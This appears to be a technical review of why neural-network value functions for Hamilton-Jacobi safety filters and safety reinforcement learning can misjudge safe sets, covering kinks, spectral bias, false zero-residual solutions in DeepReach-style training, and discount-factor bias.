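Slightly off the centre line, the rule does select a direction, but a small slope error can reverse the command. With σ = 0.1, the rounded slope 1 centimetre from the centre line is only 0.08, so an error of 0.08 can be enough. With the exact V, the error would have to exceed 1. A single wrong choice this close to the centre line does little harm, because the worse dodge from there ends only 2 centimetres short of the better one. Repeated reversals are worse, because the vehicle could have moved a metre sideways in each second it spends going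 back and forth.

Smooth filters have a different problem because they require V to fall no faster than γV. As the vehicle approaches the barrier, V changes at the rate −1 + su, where s is the slope in y and u is the sideways speed. With the exact V, full steering in either direction gives a rate of zero, which always satisfies the condition at a safe state. On the rounded centre line s is zero, so V falls at 1 metre per second however the vehicle steers. With γ = 1 per second and σ = 0.1, no steering command satisfies the condition once less than 1.92 seconds remain. An optimiser searching for the smallest correction would find none, although the vehicle could still dodge to either side for almost another second.

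Making the network larger can only narrow the region where its slope is wrong, not remove the error. A continuous slope must pass through zero to get from −1 to +1, so near the kink it is always wrong by about 1, half the size of the jump. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) uses the theorem that networks with smooth activations can approximate a function and its derivatives to any accuracy. But its proof that DeepReach converges assumes the solution's gradient is continuous everywhere, which rules out kinks.

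Rounding a peak can do less harm to the gradient. At the corridor's corner, the two gradients average to (0, −2), which still corresponds to full braking. In other examples, the average may lead to an action that doesn't work for both gradients.

### What an average error leaves out

Suppose the road in the dodge example is 6 metres wide. With σ = 0.1, the average error in the rounded V is under 2 millimetres, because almost all of the error is within 20 centimetres of the centre line. The mean squared error is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ square metres. Bansal and Tomlin reported 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for a problem with different units and described it as high accuracy. But the largest error here is 80 millimetres, at the centre line, where the filter switches between left and right.

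The false-safe rate also looks low, because the rounded V classifies only about 1% of the unsafe triangle as safe. But nearly all of that 1% is next to the triangle's tip, so a vehicle driving down the centre line will pass through it.

An error in V moves the surface V = 0 by roughly the error divided by the slope of V across the surface. The same error of 0.02 moves the surface by 0.02 where the slope is 1, but by 0.2 where the slope is 0.1.

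The gradient is even less constrained. Adding the ripple 0.01 sin(200y) to the exact V in the dodge changes no value by more than 1 centimetre, but it changes the slope by up to 2, which is enough to reverse the recommended steering in many places.

Hofgard found this kind of uneven error in a DeepReach network for two aircraft, where the fit was visibly worse when the aircraft faced each other. By symmetry, turning left and turning right are equally good when the aircraft are exactly head-on, so a kink may cause the error, although Hofgard treats the solution as smooth. After 100,000 rounds of training on the average error, another 1,000 on the largest error brought the computed unsafe set noticeably closer to the true one.

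### Slow variation first

Training adds another difficulty. Networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts, a tendency called *spectral bias*. Two groups working at the same time in 2018 produced the original evidence. In one of these groups, Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network fitted the slowest waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest. In another experiment, they added small random changes to the trained weights, which worsened the network's fit to the fast waves much more than its fit to the slow ones.

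A kink contains waves of every frequency. Over a road from −π to π metres,

|y| = π/2 − (4/π)(cos y + cos 3y/9 + cos 5y/25 + …)

On the centre line, each wave brings the total closer to zero. With the first three waves, the valley is 0.11 metres too high, and with the first ten it is still 0.03 metres too high. A network that learned these waves in order would therefore overestimate safety in the valley at first and correct the error more and more slowly. Stopping training early would leave part of that error in the filter.

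One explanation comes from the *neural tangent kernel*, a mathematical description of how very wide networks train, in which different components of the error shrink at different rates. *Spectral methods* (2026) reports that, for some architectures, high-frequency components have been shown to shrink more slowly. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) extends the discussion to equation solvers and notes that conventional iterative methods for linear algebra do the opposite, reducing high-frequency error faster. It also cites evidence that the networks' bias persists when a different training algorithm replaces gradient descent.

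The activation function affects the strength of the bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), which applies networks to a problem in theoretical physics, reports that tanh gives smoother predictions, whereas ReLU's kinks weaken the bias. Rahaman and colleagues still found the bias in ReLU networks. *Gradient Descent as a Shrinkage Operator for Spectral Bias* (2025) compares the choice of activation in a shallow network to spline smoothing, which balances the fit to the data against a penalty on some derivative of the curve. If the penalty is on the squared second derivative, it is infinite for a curve with an exact corner, so the smoother always rounds corners.

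These studies used general curves or other equations, so they don't show how quickly a safety network learns a particular kink. But they give reason to doubt that a ReLU network will learn the right corner just because it can represent one.

### Two vehicles and a cliff

The most detailed experiments with trained controllers concern a jump in the value function, which is more severe than a kink. In *Approximating Discontinuous Nash Equilibrial Values of Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) studied two cars crossing an intersection. Each car wants to cross with little acceleration and without a collision, unlike the disturbance in a safety game, which tries to cause a crash. A collision adds a penalty of 10,000 to the running cost, so the value function jumps between states where the cars can just avoid each other and states where they can't.

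Each car has a position and a speed, which with time makes five dimensions. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2023), in *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, repeated and extended the study with more methods and up to 13 dimensions. All the networks had three hidden layers of 64 units. The main comparison gave these four methods almost the same computing time, about 195 minutes each for the intersection:

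- *Supervised* training used values and gradients along 1,700 optimal trajectories, which a conventional solver had computed one starting state at a time.
- *Self-supervised* training used only the equation and the known final values, at 122,000 sampled states.
- *Hybrid* training used 1,000 of the solver's trajectories and the equation at another 60,000 states.
- *Value hardening* used only the equation, but began with a gentle collision penalty and made it steeper in 50 steps.

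The researchers then used the networks to control both cars from 600 test states and counted the collisions that the conventional solver could avoid. With tanh networks and two aggressive drivers, the collision rate was 0% for hybrid training, 0.67% for value hardening, 1.67% for supervised training and 84.8% for self-supervised training.

Ranking the methods by average error in V gives a different order from ranking them by collision rate. The self-supervised network had a mean error of 3.39, smaller than the 4.17 of value hardening, but collided more than a hundred times as often. The self-supervised network's control errors were almost three times as large on average and varied far more. When one driver was aggressive and the other was not, value hardening had a mean error of 79 and collided in 0.5% of tests, while hybrid training had a mean error of 9 and collided in 3.5%.

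A fifth method, *epigraphical* learning, provides more direct evidence about gradients. It adds a variable for how much more penalty a driver can incur, which makes the discontinuous value continuous. The network located the unsafe region well, but its controller still collided in 42.3% of the intersection tests. When Zhang and colleagues added correct values and gradients to its training, it became about as safe as hybrid training. Adding correct values alone was not enough, and hybrid training also did worse without the gradients.

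In the nine-dimensional problem, two cars meet on a narrow road and can steer as well as accelerate. Hybrid and supervised training still worked, with collision rates of 1.67% and 2.17%, but the rate for value hardening rose to 95.2%. In a separate test with a much milder penalty, value hardening needed about 110,000 training iterations per step in nine dimensions, compared with 20,000 in five. The 2022 study had suggested that random samples become less likely to land near the cliff as dimensions increase.

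In some of these tests, the activation function mattered as much as the training method. The table gives collision rates from the 2023 study, including those for a 13-dimensional problem with two drones.

| Problem | Training | tanh | ReLU | sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection (5) | Supervised | 1.67% | 2.50% | 19.5% |
| Intersection (5) | Hybrid | 0.00% | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Narrow road (9) | Supervised | 2.17% | 67.7% | 3.17% |
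| Narrow road (9) | Hybrid | 1.67% | 65.2% | 1.67% |
| Two drones (13) | Supervised | 0.17% | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| Two drones (13) | Hybrid | 0.00% | 34.0% | 0.00% |

For the intersection and the drones, ReLU did reasonably well in supervised training on correct values and much worse once the equation was part of the training. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that training on an equation requires a continuous gradient to converge. That explanation doesn't account for the narrow road, where ReLU failed even with supervised training. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, performed about as well as tanh.

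Sine did badly at the intersection but well in the other two problems, so Bansal and Tomlin's result in its favour doesn't hold for every problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sine's frequency needs tuning for each case. In *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (2025), Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues later studied networks that handle a range of driver types, and again found tanh safer and more robust than sine or ReLU in problems with 9 and 13 dimensions.

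Rounding cannot explain the 84.8% collision rate of self-supervised training, because a tanh network of the same size did well when trained on correct values. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the cause with a function that is −1 to the left of zero and 0 to the right. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the step. If a network is trained only to match this slope at random points and the correct value at the right-hand end, it can fit the training data perfectly by outputting 0 everywhere, because a random point almost never lands exactly on the step. But it would then be wrong on the entire left half. Two correct values, one on each side of the step, would be enough to reveal the error.

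## Why a small equation error can hide a wrong value function

The step is an extreme case because V itself jumps. Training on the equation alone can fail in the same way when V is continuous and only its slope jumps. DeepReach is a good example for explaining why, since many later solvers build on it.

### How DeepReach trains

DeepReach's network estimates V from a state and a time. Bansal and Tomlin gave it three layers of 512 units with sine activations, and rescaled each state variable to between −1 and 1. In most mechanical systems the controls and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly, so a formula gives the best action, the worst disturbance and the Hamiltonian H from the network's slopes.

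Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors. With τ as the time remaining, they are

- terminal error: |V(x, 0) − ℓ(x)|
- equation error: |min( −∂V/∂τ + H(x, ∇V), ℓ(x) − V(x, τ) )|

The equation error is the size of the residual. The terminal error is needed because the equation alone has useless solutions, such as any constant below the smallest value of ℓ. A constant has zero slope everywhere, so the first term in the minimum is zero. The second term is positive, so the residual is zero everywhere.

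In the first stage of training, the network learns only that V = ℓ when no time remains. This took 10,000 iterations for a three-variable game between two vehicles, and 60,000 for the problems with nine and ten variables. The second stage adds the equation error and extends training steadily from τ = 0 to the full horizon over another 100,000 iterations. This *curriculum* is meant to spread correct values from short horizons to longer ones. Each iteration uses a new batch of states drawn uniformly at random, with 65,000 states per batch in the three-variable game.

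That game has an almost exact solution for comparison. After 16 hours of training, the network misclassified 0.43% of states by volume. (The paper defines this figure as unsafe states marked safe, but then also includes safe states marked unsafe.) Bansal and Tomlin also wrote the same game in six variables, and the mean squared error rose only from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. They had no reference solution for nine and ten variables, so they showed simulated encounters instead. In problems of that size, a small residual is often the only sign of success available from training.

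### A wrong function with zero residual

In the dodge around a barrier of half-width r, only the final margin counts, so the equation is short:

∂V/∂τ = |∂V/∂y|, with V(y, 0) = |y| − r

The true solution is V = |y| + τ − r. Compare it with

W = max( |y| + τ − r, 3(τ − |y|) − r )

At τ = 0 the second expression is −3|y| − r, which is never larger than |y| − r, so W has the right starting values. At later τ the second expression is larger wherever |y| < τ/2. There W rises at 3 per second and its slope in y is +3 or −3, so the equation holds. Everywhere else W equals V, and the equation holds there too. The equation fails only on the lines y = 0 and |y| = τ/2, where the slope of W jumps. These lines have no area, so a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on one.

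W is nevertheless badly wrong. If r is 1 metre and the vehicle is on the centre line with half a second to go, it needs to move a metre sideways but can move only half a metre, so V = −0.5, whereas W = +0.5. W classifies 2/9 of the unsafe triangle, about 22%, as safe.

The slope of W also points the wrong way. Suppose the vehicle is driving straight ahead, 0.2 metres left of centre. It has to start moving left at least 0.8 seconds before it would reach the barrier. A least-restrictive filter that uses W does not intervene until 0.53 seconds before, and then steers right, towards the barrier's middle.

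Replacing the 3 with any k above 1 gives another function with the right starting values and zero residual at almost every point. Its error on the centre line is (k − 1)τ, which grows with k, so zero residual at the sampled points puts no limit on how wrong the function can be.

W is an *almost-everywhere solution*, meaning that it has a bounded slope, meets the starting condition and satisfies the equation except on a set of measure zero (one with no area, or no volume in higher dimensions). The true value function is also an almost-everywhere solution, and the viscosity test distinguishes it from the others. W fails the test at its peak on the centre line, as τ − |y| did earlier. A smooth function touching W from above there can have slope 0 in y and slope 3 in τ, which gives −3 where the test requires at least zero. The two valleys at |y| = τ/2 pass the test, so the peak is the only crease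 where W fails.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023) warned in *PINN-based viscosity solution of HJB equation* that a network trained directly on the equation can settle on the wrong solution. This can happen even without a kink. In the simplest form of their example, a point at position x moves at any chosen speed u and accumulates a penalty of x² + u² per second forever. The lowest possible total penalty is x². But −x² satisfies the same equation at every point and is also zero at x = 0, even though a sum of nonnegative penalties can't be negative. This problem has no final time, so it has no starting values that could exclude −x². DeepReach does have starting values, but W shows that they aren't enough when kinks are possible.

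### What it costs to round a crease

A smooth network rounds each crease of W over a narrow band. In the band at the peak, the slope in y changes gradually from +3 to −3 while W still rises at 3 per second, so the residual reaches 3 in the middle. Outside the band, the residual is still zero. Halving the band's width halves its contribution to the average loss but hardly changes W on either side.

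The true valley has the same problem on a smaller scale. When a network rounds it, the slope passes from −1 to +1 and the residual reaches 1 on the centre line. The average loss therefore depends on how sharp the creases are as well as on whether they belong there. If the road is 6 metres wide and the slope changes evenly across each band, the mean squared residual is about 0.0075 for W with creases 1 centimetre wide, and about 0.011 for the true V with its valley rounded over 20 centimetres. W is the better solution by this measure, even though it is wrong by a metre half a second before the barrier, while the rounded V is never wrong by more than 5 centimetres.

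More sample points help less than one might expect. If the band is 1 millimetre wide, about 11 of DeepReach's 65,000 points land in it at each iteration. Those points produce large residuals, but training can reduce the loss by making the crease narrower. To remove the crease, training would have to change W over a whole region, and the equation would fail throughout that region during the change.

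Rounding a kink doesn't always add equation error. Jimenez and colleagues give an example from their pursuit game, where V is the smaller of the capture time and the time remaining and has a peak where the two are equal. A standard smooth approximation to the minimum of the two satisfies the equation exactly, because its rate of change in time and its slope in space offset each other. A network can therefore round this peak without adding any error. Rounding does add error where two sides meet with slopes in different directions, as they do in the dodge.

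### 120 networks on a game with a known answer

This shows that wrong solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In October 2026, Jimenez and colleagues tested whether it does, using the pursuit game, for which they have an exact formula. They ran the game on the circle and on its two- and four-dimensional versions, a square and a hypercube whose opposite sides are joined, with horizons of up to 8 time units.

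They compared four ways of feeding the players' relative position into the same small tanh network, which had two hidden layers of 128 units:

- The *Fourier-feature* network received eight sine and cosine waves per coordinate, which makes it periodic automatically. This is a standard design.
- The *soft-periodic* network received the plain coordinates, and an extra loss term penalised different values on opposite faces.
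- The *min-of-charts* network computed a value for each possible way round the space and returned the smallest. In four dimensions there are 16 ways.
- The *geometric* network received the shortest displacement between the players and its length, d.

Each design had ten random starts on each of the three spaces, for a total of 120 runs across all designs. Training ran for 500,000 iterations on the circle and a million on each of the other two spaces. The table gives the median loss and, after the slash, the median root-mean-square error in V.

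| Network | Circle | Two dimensions | Four dimensions | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-feature | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ / 1.36 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ / 1.38 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ / 2.61 | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Soft-periodic | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.009 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.020 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.51 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Min-of-charts | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.004 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.003 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.009 | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Geometric | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.004 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.003 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.009 | 30 of 30 (100%) |

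An error of 1.36 is large on the circle, where V never exceeds 4.6. In four dimensions the Fourier-feature network had a lower loss than the soft-periodic one but about five times the error, although the soft-periodic loss includes the extra term. The loss did distinguish the two best designs, whose losses were 70 to 180 times lower than the Fourier-feature network's. But without a better network for comparison, someone who had trained only the Fourier-feature network would have seen a small loss that was still falling and, on the circle and in two dimensions, almost exactly the right slope next to the capture zone.

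The Fourier-feature network had learned a zigzag on the circle. The slope in space enters the equation only through its size, which should be 5 wherever the pursuer can catch the evader in time, so a slope of −5 fits as well as +5. In snapshots from a shorter run, the untrained network starts as a small random wiggle, and training steepens each part to the required size in the direction it already slopes. The resulting valleys, which Jimenez and colleagues call *folds*, remain because flattening one would raise the residual over a whole region. In two and four dimensions, the folds form a lattice.

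The soft-periodic network failed in all ten four-dimensional runs, for an unrelated reason. It had to learn how steeply V rises just outside the capture zone, and could learn this only from sample points that landed nearby. Jimenez and colleagues counted the points with d between 0.08 and 0.12 in a batch of 2,048. There were about 84 on the circle, 13 in two dimensions and 0.1 in four dimensions, or one point every ten iterations. The network learned a slope of about 3 there instead of 5, and because the equation carries values outwards from the capture zone, V was too low everywhere. This shortage of points gets worse with every added dimension. Points near a kink don't become scarce in this way, because a kink normally extends through all but one of the dimensions.

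Taking a minimum of smooth functions can create peaks but not valleys, so the min-of-charts design should have excluded folds between its charts. Its three failures arose instead because the network based V on a longer route, and one of its inputs then jumped from −2 to +2 in the middle of the space, where V is smooth. The errors were modest. Even in the worst run, the learned value was within 5% of the true value at 93% of states.

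The geometric network's perfect record should be discounted somewhat, because the network received d as an input and V in this game depends only on d and the time remaining. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that their solution relies on knowing this structure in advance, and that they can't separate the benefit of the kink in the input from the benefit of the distance itself. For a quadrotor among obstacles, an engineer would rarely know the equivalent of d.

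They list further limits. They tried only one network width, one number of Fourier waves and one training budget, and all the losses were still falling when training ended. Their measurements of both residuals and errors left out a strip of width 0.02 along the faces, and the peak where two routes tie lies on those faces. They didn't try sampling more densely where the residual is high.

For DeepReach, the most important gap is that none of the 120 runs used its curriculum. Jimenez and colleagues sampled every horizon from the start, and they say whether a curriculum prevents folds is an open question. It could help, because DeepReach first fits V = ℓ, which removes most of the random wiggles that became folds in these runs. But the curriculum doesn't penalise a false crease that grows gradually. In the dodge, the wrong part of W has zero width at τ = 0 and widens as τ grows, so W fits the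 equation at every stage.

Wrong solutions also occur outside this game. Jimenez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Golpashin and colleagues in which a physics-informed network for a one-dimensional problem reached a wrong solution from about half of ten random starts. So failure in all 30 runs seems specific to the Fourier-feature design, but the risk of reaching a wrong solution seems more general.

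### Looking for creases of the wrong shape

Jimenez and colleagues also built a test that can expose a fold without knowing V. The true V in their game is semiconcave, which allows peaks but no valleys, and its upward curvature is at most 1/(0.2d). The test estimates that curvature from three points in a line, spaced h apart:

( V(x + h) − 2V(x) + V(x − h) ) / h²

At a valley with slopes −5 and +5, this *second difference* equals 10/h, or 500 at their spacing of h = 0.02. The permitted maximum at a distance of 0.5 is 10, so the second difference is 50 times the maximum.

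They applied the test at 40,000 random positions with 4 time units remaining. On the circle they used one direction at each position, and in the larger spaces they used eight random ones. They skipped positions near the capture zone or next to a peak. For each network they recorded the largest ratio of measured to permitted curvature:

- In the runs that had found the true solution, the largest ratio was between 0.4 and 8.4.
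- In the 30 Fourier-feature runs, it was between 88 and 883.
- In the three min-of-charts failures, it was 20.7, 24.2 and 33.1.

A threshold of 10 separates these groups perfectly, but Jimenez and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. It works less well for the soft-periodic failures in four dimensions, where eight of the ten exceeded it. The two most accurate did not, because their main fault was a slope that was too shallow, not a fold.

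The test complements the residual because a narrower fold adds less to the average residual, while its second difference rises until the fold is narrower than the spacing h. The points need to be separated so that they can straddle the crease of a perfectly sharp valley. Exact differentiation at a single point would miss the crease, since it measures only the smooth surface on one side.

This test is hard to use on a safety filter because it needs a curvature limit. Jimenez and colleagues could derive one because their Hamiltonian is convex and they knew the form of V. They note that the test also works for concave Hamiltonians with the sign reversed. In the dodge, the reversed test would flag the peak of W, but it would also reject the correct V for the cart between two walls, because that V has a legitimate peak.

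### Which way the error points

Jimenez and colleagues use the convexity of the Hamiltonian to prove that, in the pursuit game, a false solution never lies above the true V. A fold acts like an extra place where the pursuer can catch the evader, which can only shorten the evader's survival. These errors therefore make an evader that relies on the learned V more cautious.

When no disturbance opposes the controller, the error is in the opposite direction. Jimenez and colleagues don't cover this case, and the derivation below doesn't come from a published source. Let W be any almost-everywhere solution of the safety equation with a maximising controller and no disturbance.

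1. Replace W at each point by its average over a tiny neighbourhood, which makes it smooth. Wherever W is below ℓ, the equation says that ∂W/∂τ = H(x, ∇W) at almost every point. So the averaged W rises with τ at the average of H.
2. Without a disturbance, H is convex in the gradient, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average gradient. The averaged W therefore satisfies ∂W/∂τ ≥ H(x, ∇W), up to an error that vanishes as the neighbourhood shrinks.
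3. When the system moves under an action u, the time remaining falls, and W changes at the rate −∂W/∂τ + ∇W · f(x, u). The second term is at most H, so the total is at most zero. No action can make W rise while it is below ℓ.
4. Now follow the best possible trajectory from any state until W equals ℓ, which happens at the latest when time runs out. Since W hasn't risen on the way, its value at the start was at least ℓ at that moment. And ℓ at that moment is at least the smallest margin on the whole trajectory, which is V.

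Hence W ≥ V at every state. In a safety problem with only a controller, a false solution can overestimate safety but never underestimate it. The counterexample is consistent with this, since its W is the maximum of V and another term. Ordinary rounding at a valley also overestimates safety, so the two errors add up.

The result applies only to functions that satisfy the equation exactly at almost every point. A trained network also has other errors, such as the shallow slopes in the soft-periodic runs, and these can be in either direction. The derivation also doesn't show how often training reaches a false solution, and we can't infer that for a single controller from the experiments on the pursuit game.

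With a disturbance, no general rule survives. Return to the example in which the controller moves y and the wind moves z, each at up to 1 m/s, but let the final score be |y| − |z|. Each player can add τ to its own distance, the two gains cancel, and V = |y| − |z| at every horizon. The equation is ∂V/∂τ = |∂V/∂y| − |∂V/∂z|. The following function has the right starting values and satisfies it almost everywhere:

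W = max( |y| + τ, 3(τ − |y|) ) + min( −|z| − τ, 3(|z| − τ) )

With half a second remaining, W is zero at both (y, z) = (0, 1), where the true value is −1, and (y, z) = (1, 0), where the true value is +1. W is therefore too optimistic at one point and too pessimistic at the other. Most safety filters for real vehicles include a disturbance, so an engineer can't correct for false solutions by shifting the threshold in a known direction.

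### What the convergence theorems cover

Several theorems establish that physics-informed networks converge, and the counterexample is consistent with them. De Ryck and Mishra (2024) review this theory in *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* and stress how much the error depends on the equation's regularity and stability. Regularity is the smoothness of the true solution. Stability means that any function that nearly satisfies the equation is close to the true solution. W satisfies the dodge equation at almost every point but is far from V on the centre line, so the equation is not stable when the residual is measured as an average. Jimenez and colleagues point out that first-order Hamilton-Jacobi equations have the required stability only among viscosity solutions, and the loss does not restrict the network to those.

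Hofgard's theorem is the closest to DeepReach. Under its conditions, the network's values converge uniformly to the true ones as the loss goes to zero, so even the largest error disappears. The theorem requires the smooth solution already mentioned and a loss equal to the largest residual anywhere, whereas DeepReach uses the average. Hofgard leaves equations without a smooth solution as an open problem.

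The theorem's requirement of a smooth solution matters here. Under the largest-residual loss, W would have a high loss, because its rounded peak has a residual of 3 however narrow the peak is. But smooth approximations of the true V would also have a high loss. Any smooth function close to V in the dodge must be nearly flat in y somewhere near the centre line while still rising at about 1 per second, so its largest residual is always about 1. The loss therefore can't approach zero as the approximation approaches V, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

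*Convergence of Physics-informed Neural Networks for Fully Nonlinear PDE's*, by Arakelyan and Barkhudaryan (2025), proves convergence to the viscosity solution itself for a class of second-order equations. In this class, any function that passes one half of the viscosity test stays below any function that passes the other half. The proof considers only what the paper calls the "high regularity setting", where one can evaluate the equation at every point, which excludes a V with kinks.

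An approximation can have a small average residual but a large error even when the true solution is smooth. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied control problems with random noise, which adds a smoothing term to the equation. They measured the residual by averaging its p-th power, where p = 2 gives the usual mean squared loss. For at least one equation in their class with n state variables, and any p up to n/4, they proved that a function can match the final values exactly and have an arbitrarily small residual, yet be arbitrarily far from the true solution. The squared loss is therefore unreliable for that equation when it has eight or more variables. They also proved that a small residual guarantees a small error when p is large enough, but the required p grows in proportion to n.

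Wang, Li and colleagues therefore trained on the largest residual. At each iteration, their program moves the sampled points 20 steps towards places where the residual is largest, then updates the network at those points. The average relative error fell from 3.47% to 0.27% on a test problem with 100 variables, and from 6.74% to 0.95% with 250 variables. Raising the power p in the loss didn't work. The error was 54% with p = 8 and 113% with p = 16, which they attribute to the difficulty of training on such a loss.

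Their method suits equations with smooth solutions, and kinks remove much of its advantage. In the pursuit game on the circle, the true V has a peak at the point opposite the pursuer, where a smooth network's slope has to pass through zero. The equation ∂V/∂τ = 1 − 0.2|∇V| then requires V to change with τ at a rate of 1. If enough time remains for a capture, the true V doesn't change with τ there, so the residual has size 1. At the bottom of a false fold, the slope also passes through zero and V doesn't change with τ, so the residual again has size 1. The correct crease and the false one therefore have the same largest residual and differ only in shape, since the first is a peak and the second a valley.

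## How reinforcement learning shifts and blurs the boundary

Reinforcement learning uses the recursion V(x) = min(ℓ(x), max over u of V(x⁺)) instead of the differential equation, so it does not require the slope of V. But the plain recursion has many wrong solutions, and the usual fix moves the boundary of the safe set outwards, into states where failure can no longer be avoided. Training adds more errors, some of which are largest where two manoeuvres are equally good.

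### Why the recursion needs a discount

A learner starts from an arbitrary guess at V and applies the recursion many times, relying on the influence of that guess fading. This works if the recursion is a *contraction*, meaning that each application shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. Every starting guess then leads to the same answer.

The safety recursion is not a contraction. Suppose the initial guess is −3 metres at every state, and a car is parked 10 metres from the wall. The car can stay where it is, so the correct value is 10, but the recursion returns min(10, −3) = −3 no matter how many times one applies it.

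Wrong solutions of this kind can only be too low. If W satisfies the plain recursion at every state, then the best action never lowers W, and W never exceeds the current margin. The controller can therefore keep the margin at or above the starting value of W forever, so the true V is at least W.

Fisac and colleagues restored the contraction by mixing in the present margin:

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min( ℓ(x), max over u of V(x⁺) )

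The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Taking a minimum or a maximum never widens the largest gap between two guesses, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it. For the parked car with γ = 0.99, one update changes −3 to −2.87, and repeated updates bring it to 10.

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. With γ = 0.99, the episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step. If it ends before a crash would have happened, that crash doesn't count.

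### How far the boundary moves

If a chain of states leads unavoidably to failure, and the margin ℓ is 1 at every state until the last, where it is −1 and remains −1, then the true V is −1 everywhere on the chain. The discounted recursion gives (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ one step before failure, (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ² two steps before, and 1 − 2γᵏ k steps before.

This value is positive once γᵏ falls below one half. At γ = 0.99, the recursion therefore classifies a doomed state as safe if failure is at least 69 steps away. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is 693 steps. The error is part of the exact solution of the discounted recursion, so better training can't remove it.

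The table applies this to the car, assuming 50 steps per second and letting the gap go negative beyond the wall, as before. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, but a filter that uses the discounted V starts braking with less than that distance left.

| γ | Chain looks safe from | Filter brakes at | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 3.4 m | 19 m/s |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22.5 m | 13 m/s |
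| 0.999 | 693 steps | 37.4 m | 5 m/s |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 39.7 m | 1.6 m/s |

The discounted value is never below the true value V. Substituting V into the right-hand side of the discounted recursion gives (1 − γ)ℓ + γV, because the minimum there equals V(x). This result is at least V because ℓ is at least V. A higher input never produces a lower output, so further applications never lower the result, and they converge to the discounted value. The discount can therefore make an unsafe state look safe, but never the reverse. The same argument holds with a worst-case disturbance.

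Discounting most distorts the values of states just outside the safe set, because they fail late and by a small amount. A car braking from 20 m/s at 39 metres from the wall reaches it after 3.4 seconds and overshoots by 1 metre. From 10 metres away, it reaches the wall after half a second, and even γ = 0.99 leaves its value well below zero.

The safe set now depends on the size of ℓ as well as its sign, whereas with the exact V it depended only on the sign. At γ = 0.99, if the margin at failure is −9 instead of −1, states on the chain look safe when they are at least 230 steps before failure, instead of 69. If the margin is −0.1, they look safe from 10 steps before failure. If a simulator stops at the moment of contact, with a final margin of exactly zero, every earlier state on the chain looks safe for any γ below 1.

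Discounting also moves and softens kinks before any network is involved. For the cart moving right at 2 m/s in the 8-metre corridor, the exact V has a peak at x = 3. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps per second, the future distance from the right wall counts for less, so the peak moves to about x = 3.2 and the change in slope at the peak shrinks from 2 to about 1.6.

In problems that also require reaching a goal, the same type of discount has the opposite effect. An episode that ends early has usually not reached the goal yet, so it counts as a failure. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that, for any γ, their discounted recursion never classifies a state as a success if success is impossible from there, and that its set of successes approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. The proof covers the exact solution, and their trained networks did not keep the property.

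### One update, step by step

Q-learning stores a value Q(x, u) for each action in each state. This is the worst margin if the system takes action u now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the car coasts for one second from 60 metres at 20 m/s, which brings it to 40 metres. The stored value for coasting is 15. At the new state, the stored values are 6 for braking, −12 for coasting and −30 for accelerating. With γ = 0.99, the update has four steps:

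1. Take the best value at the new state, which is 6.
2. Compare it with the present margin of 60 and keep the smaller, which is 6.
3. Mix in the present margin: 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.54. This is the *target*.
4. Move the stored value part of the way to the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes from 15 to 14.15.

The correct value is zero, as in the earlier calculation. The discount accounts for 0.6 of the target's error, and the wrong value at the next state accounts for 5.94. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*.

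For large problems, the critic network replaces the table, and a slowly updated copy of it usually supplies the values in step 1. If the actions are continuous, the program can't compare them all, so the actor network outputs one. *CrossSafe* (2026) describes this arrangement for safety filters.

Accounting for a disturbance requires a third network. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic Q(x, u, d), an actor that outputs a control and an adversary that outputs a disturbance. Training alternates between adjusting the critic to fit its target, the actor to raise Q and the adversary to lower it. The value of a state is Q at the actor's control and the adversary's disturbance, so its accuracy depends on both networks.

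### Raising the discount factor during training

The standard remedy for the shifted boundary is *annealing*, which means starting with a small γ and raising it towards 1. Chen and colleagues raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 for the discounted baseline in their experiments. In *Deep QP Safety Filter*, Kim and Kim (2026) raised the per-step γ from about 0.905 to 0.9999.

Annealing γ toward 1 weakens the contraction that made learning stable. The recursion needs 69 applications to halve an old error at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. These numbers match those in the chain because an old error shrinks by a factor of γ with each application, just as the effect of a failure shrinks by γ with each step. Raising γ therefore lets more distant failures affect the learned values, but it also makes errors last longer.

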